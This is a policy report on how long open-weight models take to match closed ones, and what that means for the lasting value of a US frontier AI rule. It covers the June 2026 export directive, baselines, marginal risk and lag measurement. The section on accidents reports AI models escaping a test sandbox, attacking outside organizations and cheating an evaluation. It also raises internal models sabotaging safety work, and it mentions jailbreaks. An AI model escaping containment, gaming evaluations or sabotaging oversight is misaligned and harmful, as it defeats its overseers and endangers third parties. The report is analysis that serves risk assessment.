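# Open-weight capability lag and how long a US frontier AI rule's risk reduction lasts

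## The question and the terms it needs

Open-weight capability lag is the time between the first closed AI model to reach a given level of capability and the first open-weight model to match it. Customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The lag matters to US policy because the US government can require safeguards on American companies' closed models but has no comparable power over a foreign laboratory that later publishes an equally capable model. A rule on the American companies might therefore prevent a harm altogether or only delay it for the length of the lag, which makes a large difference to the rule's value.

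### June 2026

Both kinds of model made news in the same week. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most capable models of the US company Anthropic. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

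The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarizes press reports that another US company warned officials that researchers could reach Anthropic's unrestricted hacking capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed this, saying it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already public. It also argued that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. That argument matters here, whatever the truth about the jailbreak, because restricting one model achieves little if people can get the same capability elsewhere.

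The restriction was short. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the limits on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day.

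Meanwhile the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model to that point on one widely used index. Accounts differ on the date. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the release on the day after the Commerce order. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), explains the discrepancy. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June, and the weights followed on 16 June under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. The later date matters here because nobody outside Z.ai could copy the model before then.

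GLM-5.2 did not equal the models that Commerce had restricted. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that had stayed on sale throughout. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports one test of office work in which Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. On the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's in about 86 of 100 pairings, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's in about 63. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said he expected an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year, which implies that GLM-5.2 did not.

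Graylin and Rosenwasser read the release as a response to the Commerce order, and the marketing may well have been one. In documentation quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai promised "no regional limits". But training a 753-billion-parameter model takes far longer than a weekend, so GLM-5.2 would have existed even if Commerce had done nothing, and Z.ai would probably have published it at about the same time. An analyst estimating the effect of the June restriction therefore has to include GLM-5.2 both in the scenario with the restriction and in the one without it.

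### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. They determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external disk, though running the model requires far more expensive equipment. Journalists often call models with released weights "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because their developers commonly keep the training data private.

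Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it, record it and ban the customer. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and stop attacks. These defenses don't stop every attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when someone finds a vulnerability in a closed model, the developer can fix it for all users at once.

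Publishing the weights ends that control. A user who runs them on private hardware can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and no outside company sees what the user asks. Travis Lanham of the security firm Armadin told Axios that an attacker can work "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". GLM-5.2 had few refusals to remove. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, described by The Next Web, it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible weapons uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

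A developer also can't take a published model back. Willison, writing the day after GLM-5.2's weights appeared, found nine companies already offering the model through a single marketplace. If Z.ai had then closed its own service and deleted the download page, those copies would have kept working. Commerce could reverse its June order, and Anthropic could switch its models off and on again, but nobody can remotely disable weights that other people have already downloaded.

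What criminals manage in practice may trail well behind what a holder of the weights could do. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who follows Russian-language hacking forums, told Axios that users there were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be jailbroken. He also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen was not very good, and that the skill needed to use these tools at scale had not caught up with the desire to do so. It therefore helps to distinguish the capability lag, which ends when an open-weight model matches the closed one, from the effective lag, which ends when the people a rule is meant to stop can actually use that capability without safeguards. The effective lag may end much later.

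### What binds American developers

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached. In this report, a frontier AI rule is a binding US requirement on the developers of closed frontier models, such as testing, safeguards or controlled access. The federal government has no standing rule of this kind, only a voluntary framework and a power that it used once, abruptly, in June.

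The framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build classified tests of hacking ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may submit such models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permitting requirements, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird. The framework "reportedly" does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web.

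The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. In late June, a second developer, which Graylin and Rosenwasser identify as OpenAI, limited the first release of its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Export controls are the instrument with force behind it. Commerce acted against Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal footing is uncertain too. The letter treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce took the opposite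 view of remote access to software, and to a pending bill that would grant the very power the letter assumed. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it. In any event the letter did not reach open-weight models. It bound a single American company and its closed models, and a Chinese laboratory publishing its own weights from China needs no American export license. (A January 2025 rule did extend controls to model weights, but the administration chose not to enforce it.)

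Two states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It classifies developers by training compute and revenue, so an American company that published its weights would still fall under it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 with broadly similar duties, and it too has no general exemption for open-weight models. Neither state could probably enforce its law against a Beijing laboratory that does no business in that state. Illinois may join them, since its legislature passed a comparable bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

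These state laws may not survive in their present form. The law firm Lathrop GPM links the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws, and Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily suspend some of them. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June essay for binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. A federal frontier AI rule is therefore under discussion, and the agency that wrote one would have to estimate its benefits.

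China requires any AI service offered to its public to pass a security assessment and register with the state, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. These rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, as the Stanford scholar Graham Webster notes in The Next Web, and they did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2.

### The comparison an agency has to make

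Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, and earlier orders did so before that. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) gives the history. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, oversees these assessments and issues the guidance for them, called Circular A-4. Rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more get the closest scrutiny. This threshold appears in *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the public docket of OIRA, the OMB office that reviews the rules. A binding requirement on the largest AI companies could easily cross the threshold. A private letter to one company or a voluntary framework for developers is not a regulation of this sort.

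The 2003 version of the circular applies. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the older text. In October 2025, OMB's review office issued a memo that cuts the time for reviewing deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. The memo concerns the removal of rules and does not replace the circular. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) criticizes the memo sharply. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, February 2026) still treats the 2003 text as current.

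The choice of version affects how the benefits of a frontier AI rule are counted. Under the 2003 text, which is the present guidance, an analysis should focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision gave analysts more room to count those effects. A cyberattack or an epidemic that a frontier AI rule prevented might have done most of its damage in other countries, and the avoided damage there would not be counted in the main total under the present guidance.

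Any such analysis depends on its baseline, the world as it would be without the rule. The Mercatus Center, which grades agencies' analyses, asks whether each one describes the likely state of the world without federal intervention "not just now but in the future". The future matters most with AI. Suppose that a closed model becomes able to plan a serious network intrusion in January, and that an open-weight model matches it in September. An agency that kept January as its baseline would credit the rule with blocking those intrusions indefinitely. This would greatly overstate the benefit, since from September onward the capability is available without safeguards whether the rule exists or not. A critic who concluded that the rule achieves nothing because the open-weight model was coming anyway would overlook the rule's benefit during the eight months before September.

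The baseline also includes what developers would do voluntarily. Anthropic had Fable 5's safeguards tested against attacks for thousands of hours before launch, though no binding federal rule required it. A rule's benefit is only what it adds to such efforts and to the state laws already in force. It may add much more for a careless developer than for a careful one.

Robinson highlights a warning in both versions of the circular that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". She also observes that the analyses of some major regulations contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. Analysts of a frontier AI rule will be strongly tempted to describe its benefits only in prose, because the harms it aims to prevent are rare or have not happened yet.

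### Removal, delay and time to adapt

An analyst might say that a frontier AI rule removes a particular risk. This is true only if the danger lies in something about closed models that open-weight models will not reproduce, or if the lag is permanent. The claim is strong and needs its own evidence for each risk. Showing that safeguards work on the closed model is not enough, because even perfect safeguards on Fable 5 could have no effect on what a later Z.ai model will do for an anonymous user.

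If a downloadable model will eventually offer the same capability, the rule delays the risk. The delay benefit is the expected harm avoided because the capability becomes available without safeguards later than it otherwise would. This benefit can be large. If an attack that would have destroyed a hospital's records in March is not possible until November, the hospital gets eight months of normal service that a later attack cannot undo. The benefit grows with the length of the lag and the harm that each month would have brought, so estimating it requires figures for both. Those figures are disputed. Axios reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026, while Stanford's AI Index reported that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality.

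A delay may also leave time for adaptation, which means measures that lower the harm a capability can do once it is widely available, such as patching software. The exemption of 26 June gave Mythos 5 to organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure while most other users still had to wait. If those organizations find and repair their own flaws before an open-weight model of the same strength appears, attackers who download it will have fewer flaws to exploit, and the rule will keep reducing risk after the lag has closed. The size of that reduction depends on how much the defenders repair in that time, and the June directive shut them out along with everyone else for its first two weeks.

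## Which risks end when open-weight models catch up

A frontier AI rule covers several dangers, and the lag limits its value against only some of them. A criminal who wants help breaking into a bank can use any sufficiently capable model, so safeguards on a closed model stop protecting the bank once the criminal can download an equally capable open-weight one. An accident inside a developer's test systems happens because the developer is running a powerful model there. A similar model on someone else's server doesn't prevent that accident, so the rule can still reduce the risk after open-weight models catch up. An analyst should therefore sort the harms by how each would come about before measuring any lag.

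Most of the risks such rules address arise through four routes. Outsiders can misuse a closed model through the developer's service. Thieves can steal its weights. The developer's own systems, including models it has never released, can cause an accident or escape its control. Finally, some harms require a capability at great scale, such as very large numbers of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) running at once. For each route, the analyst asks how much of the rule's protection remains when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

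### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea into the debate over open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

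Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open-weight models. The analyst then gives evidence of what those models add, judges how easily new defenses could cope with it, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In two trial assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because users could retrain open image models to depict a particular person and nobody could withdraw the models. The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024 and is weak evidence about the models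 of 2026, but the method is still useful.

They asked what an open-weight model adds to a world that has closed ones. An analyst of a US rule instead needs to ask what a closed model without the required safeguards would add to a world that already has an equally capable open-weight one. If it would add almost nothing, the safeguards no longer reduce that harm.

Which risks end when open-weight models catch up depends on the baseline used to measure added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, each new model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risk of open release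 should be judged by marginal risk, but says companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk, because otherwise many small increases could lead to the release of something unacceptably dangerous.

Developers have since used marginal risk to judge themselves against each other, which is more controversial. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, so the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues observe that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

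This objection is a good argument against using marginal risk to decide what is acceptable. It is a weaker argument against using marginal risk to estimate what a rule changes, which is the purpose of a cost-benefit analysis. The baseline for that estimate has to include existing open-weight models and those likely to arrive. The analyst should still report the total risk beside the marginal figure, because a rule can have a small effect on a very large danger. The marginal figure should also be an absolute number rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

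### Misuse and theft

A rule's protection against misuse mostly ends once open-weight models catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems can do, so it moves as they improve. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The first model to reach a given level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of reproducing that level then falls fast. Toner says a high-end gaming chip can often do what took a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Most catastrophic misuse involves a fixed capability, so a model that can help a novice hack the grid remains dangerous after better models are released.

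Some of the rule's protection may remain after open-weight models catch up. Williams and colleagues list the conditions under which one company could drop its misuse safeguards without raising the total risk, given that an equally capable but less protected model exists. Attackers would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold. A would-be attacker may stay with a famous chatbot because they don't know about the alternative, and moving from a closed service to a downloaded model can mean finding hardware and making the software work. The remaining protection, which lasts until the effective lag ends, is therefore probably greatest against impulsive or unskilled people and smallest against organized groups.

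Theft follows a similar pattern, except that it can end the lag early. Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything that publication would have given them, and so does everyone else if the thief posts the files. Security requirements therefore protect the lag, and an analyst who credits a rule with several months of delay is assuming that nobody steals the model in that time.

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, there is little reason to steal the closed model's weights. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company adjust a model's security if publicly available models with weaker security have much the same capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to permit that comparison. The benefit of guarding a model's weights therefore ends when an open-weight model matches it, but the same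 locks and staff checks also protect the developer's next model, which nobody has matched yet.

The consequences of a theft during the lag could also outlast the lag. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an adversary could use stolen weights to automate its own AI research. An adversary that did this for eight months would keep the results after open-weight models had caught up with the stolen model.

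### Accidents in the developer's own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, as Stanciuc recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

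In both cases, the danger came from the developers' own work rather than from a malicious customer getting help from a model. OpenAI's test would have gone wrong in the same way even if an equally capable open-weight model had been widely available that month. A rule that made such tests safer would therefore reduce this risk just as much after open-weight models catch up.

The risks combine differently. An attacker who already has one suitable model gains little from a second, so a second model adds few attacks. Accident risk accumulates because each developer's system can fail independently. Williams and colleagues describe a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could double that probability. If the two are independent, the exact total is 1.99%, so making one safe removes almost half the risk even if the other is unchanged.

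This reasoning weakens if the probabilities are very high. In the discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one side argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each must account for a substantial part of the total risk. The other side replies with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The combined chance is then 99.2%, and making one developer completely safe lowers it only to 96%. Analysts who think a catastrophe elsewhere is nearly certain will conclude that a US rule reduces risk only a little, though few cost-benefit analyses will start from that assumption.

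Marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues defined it, does not cover this route, because their framework concerns intentional misuse and a footnote sets AI takeover scenarios aside. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has the same limit for a different reason. Its method first estimates each risk without AI and then adds the effect of AI, but loss of control over an AI system has no baseline without AI. Toner also excludes takeover from her argument about fixed capabilities. Even if open-weight models make misuse safeguards redundant, it would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the whole of a rule is redundant.

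Published lags usually count from a closed model's release, so an open-weight model that has caught up with a developer's public product may still be well behind the model the developer uses internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview running internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Internal models may have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model in that position could sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of its successor.

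Some internal risks do end when open-weight models catch up. An employee who wants to use the company's model for a cyberattack could, like an outside attacker, eventually download an equivalent one instead. The analyst should count that harm as misuse and keep the accident row for failures that depend on what the developer itself runs.

### Harm that needs scale

Downloading a model's weights gives someone its capability but not the computers to run many copies of it. A harm that needs only one good answer becomes possible as soon as an open-weight model can supply it, but one that needs thousands of agents working for weeks also requires money and chips. Kapoor and colleagues count the cost of computing among the barriers that can remain after a model's release. Toner similarly notes that export controls can limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, though they cannot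 stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

Suppose, for illustration, that an automated fraud campaign needs 10,000 agents and that each costs $2 an hour to run. The campaign would cost $480,000 a day, which most criminal groups could not pay for long. If the price fell by 90%, it would cost $48,000 a day and more groups could afford it. A government with its own data centers could have run the campaign as soon as the weights were released. Once open-weight models catch up, this protection is therefore partly redundant, and how much depends on the attacker.

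Closed developers are among the few organizations able to run enormous numbers of agents. The risk that a developer's own agents will behave badly in bulk is an accident risk, so the benefit of reducing it lasts even after open-weight models catch up. If the risk is that a customer will rent the agents for an attack, safeguards on the closed service help for as long as the customer cannot afford to run the open-weight equivalent. How long the benefit lasts is harder to estimate for this route than for the others, because it depends on future computing prices and how many agents an attack would need.

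### What developers would do anyway

The rule can be credited with a benefit, even a permanent one, only if developers would not have provided it voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect on 8 July, already includes access controls, protections against the theft of weights, and classifiers that screen requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The company says it will maintain or improve these measures whatever its competitors do. A federal rule that required only these same measures would not change what Anthropic does this year.

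Suppose a developer's voluntary safeguards stop 90 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse, and a rule raises that number to 95. (These figures are invented.) The rule prevents five attempts, although a careless analysis would credit it with all 95. If another developer stops only 40, the same rule prevents 55. A single industry average would hide this difference in the rule's effect. Such differences are plausible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe wide disparities in safety practice between companies, and note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

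Voluntary safeguards can also change during the life of a rule. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit unilaterally to the recommendations. A ten-year baseline that assumes today's voluntary practice will continue may therefore understate what a binding rule adds.

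Open-weight progress could weaken the safeguards that companies would keep without the rule. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If an open-weight release triggered this clause for misuse, the rule would keep OpenAI's safeguards in place, but this would reduce risk only slightly because attackers could use the open-weight model anyway. If a company used the same reasoning to relax the controls on its internal agents, total risk would rise, and a rule that prevented this would reduce risk much more.

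The baseline also includes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on them regularly. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A federal rule that required another report would largely duplicate these duties, but one that specified how securely a developer must test its agents would add a new requirement.

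### Whether US regulation alone achieves anything

US regulation by itself can delay misuse until open-weight models catch up, and it can also reduce accidents in the developers' own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the US government can require them to contain their agents better without China's cooperation. Some commentators argue that US regulation alone achieves nothing, because people elsewhere will use cheap Chinese open-weight models and American companies will only lose customers. This is largely right about misuse after open-weight models catch up.

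Defenders of regulation reply that the most capable systems stay closed and carry risks of their own. The July incidents support them, but a US rule lowers only the American share of the accident risk. A Chinese laboratory that tests an equally powerful agent adds its own chance of an escape. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company has an interest in this argument, which excuses it from making burdensome promises alone. The argument has less force against a binding rule than against a voluntary pause, because a rule would slow careful and careless American developers together. It still applies between countries. A rule that delayed American laboratories by more than their lead could move the frontier, and its accidents, beyond the reach of US law. A few weeks of extra testing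 would be much less likely to do so.

The wording of the rule may matter more than either argument. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's incidents, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers events during tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies the unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment as a structural weakness of current rules. A US rule whose duties began only when a model went on sale would not have applied to a test of an unreleased model, so an analyst should not credit it with reducing the risk from such tests.

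An analyst can complete the following table for a particular rule, splitting a row where different attackers would face very different costs.

| Route | Does the benefit expire when an open-weight model matches? | Evidence that would show it | Figures to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the closed model | Mostly; some protection lasts until attackers can switch | The open-weight model performs as well on the harmful task itself, and attackers are using it | Date of the match; date attackers can switch; attempts stopped with and without the rule |
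| Thieves steal the weights | Yes for the matched model, no for newer ones | Public models offer the same capabilities as the guarded weights | Yearly chance of theft with and without the rule; months of lag a theft would remove |
| Accidents or loss of control in the developer's systems | No, unless the rule pushes frontier work abroad | Incidents in the developer's own testing and internal use; duties that apply before release | Yearly chance of a serious incident with and without the rule, for each developer |
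| Harm that needs scale | Partly, and faster for rich attackers | The cost of running enough agents falls within a plausible attacker's budget | Number of agents needed; cost per agent; attackers able to pay, year by year |

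## How to measure the lag in general capability

To fill in the first row of that table, an analyst needs the date on which an open-weight model matches a closed one. The analyst first chooses a scale on which both kinds of model have scores. The lag is then D − T(S), where D is the day the developer publishes the open-weight model's weights, S is that model's score, and T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher.

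Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to major open-weight releases since May 2024. He measured capability with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

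A different date or scale would have changed the measured lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Moonshot had begun selling access to K3.1 Pro through its own service that day. Using that date gives a lag of 52 days, but until 4 November Moonshot could still refuse requests and ban users like any closed developer. On Artificial Analysis' other main scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Fable 5.1 only 53, so the comparison should be with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, which puts the lag on that index between 35 and 64 days.

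### Lag at release, lag today and average lag

By 3 December the lag, counted from 1 September, had grown to 93 days. It had increased by one day every day because nobody had published the weights of a stronger model in the meantime. The release of a stronger open-weight model cuts the lag suddenly, and then the lag grows again until the next such release.

The lag can swing by months. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which the company had scheduled for 27 July. If no stronger open-weight model appeared before K3.1 Pro, the lag rose to 194 days on 3 November and dropped to 64 the next morning. The average from 27 July to 3 November was about 145 days. A defensible estimate of the lag that autumn could therefore be two, five or six months, depending on whether it used the lag just after K3.1 Pro's release, the average before it or the peak.

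A cost-benefit analysis depends on how long a particular level of capability remains available only from closed models, and the lag at release understates this. When K3.1 Pro's weights were released, it passed every level between K3's score and 337 at once, and closed models had reached the lower of those levels well before 1 September. For example, Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic released Fable 5, the model at the center of the June restrictions, on 9 June and that it scored at least 323 but less than 337. K3.1 Pro therefore passed it on 4 November, 148 days later. This is an upper limit, because another open-weight model could have passed it sooner. An official who used the 64-day lag at release to value safeguards on Fable 5 would have counted less than half of those 148 days.

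Averaging the lag across capability levels therefore best matches the definition of capability lag. Averaging it across days is a reasonable substitute. The lag at release is best used as a lower bound.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single test covers the whole period. Models reach nearly full marks on most tests within a few years, after which the tests cannot distinguish good models from better ones, and few models have scores on every test. A simple average of scores is therefore a poor way to compare models across the period. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests. When the company replaces some of the tests, scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one. Raschka wanted to compare models from different years, so he used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis'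 *AI Trends* describes as an estimate from item response theory.

Psychologists developed item response theory to score exams in which students answer different questions. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and it estimates both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For AI models, the simplest version gives model i an ability θᵢ and task j a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the probability of success at

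p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Two models that never took the same test can still have comparable scores if other models took both tests and so link them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, uses this version, rescaled so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored it at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

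The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical framework, which places model ability and the difficulty of whole benchmarks on one scale. The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. Fourteen of the benchmarks, mostly older ones, use scores reported by developers. The zero point is arbitrary, but a 10-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

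All these scales reduce a model to one number, which hides uneven ability. Kimi K3 ranked first on a public leaderboard for website code but was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5 on a test of professional office work, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). An analyst concerned about one particular harm needs a lag for that harm, with the general figure as a starting point and a check.

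### The published estimates

Epoch AI has published two averages for the lag. In October 2025, it measured the time between closed and open-weight models reaching the same ECI score, across all the scores that both had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounded to three in its headline. The lag varied a great deal within the period, and for a few weeks in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

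In May 2026, Epoch AI switched to averaging the lag across days. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Because the two studies averaged over different things, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew.

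CAISI's estimates are longer. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, so the lag at release was just over six months.

A study posted on a web forum in 2026 measured the lag on 17 individual benchmarks rather than on a composite score. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. This gave about 110 measurements. The recent lag was 8 to 10 months on the eight benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on the nine with public questions.

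METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. Using a simplified fit to METR's data, Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. This lag is close to Epoch's estimate of four months, but the two sources imply different gaps in task length. Mozilla's fit implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can on the same date. Epoch's 8-point gap would imply a ratio of about three, using its rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to a doubling of task length.

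Two more series measure the lag of individual releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the 23 open-weight models that had set a new open-weight record on the Intelligence Index by June 2026 lagged by between 2.2 and 9.8 months at release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, so they divided the history of language models into three eras and chose tests for each. In the present era of agents, they found that an open-weight model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six.

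| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average across ECI scores since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average across days, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under stricter matching |
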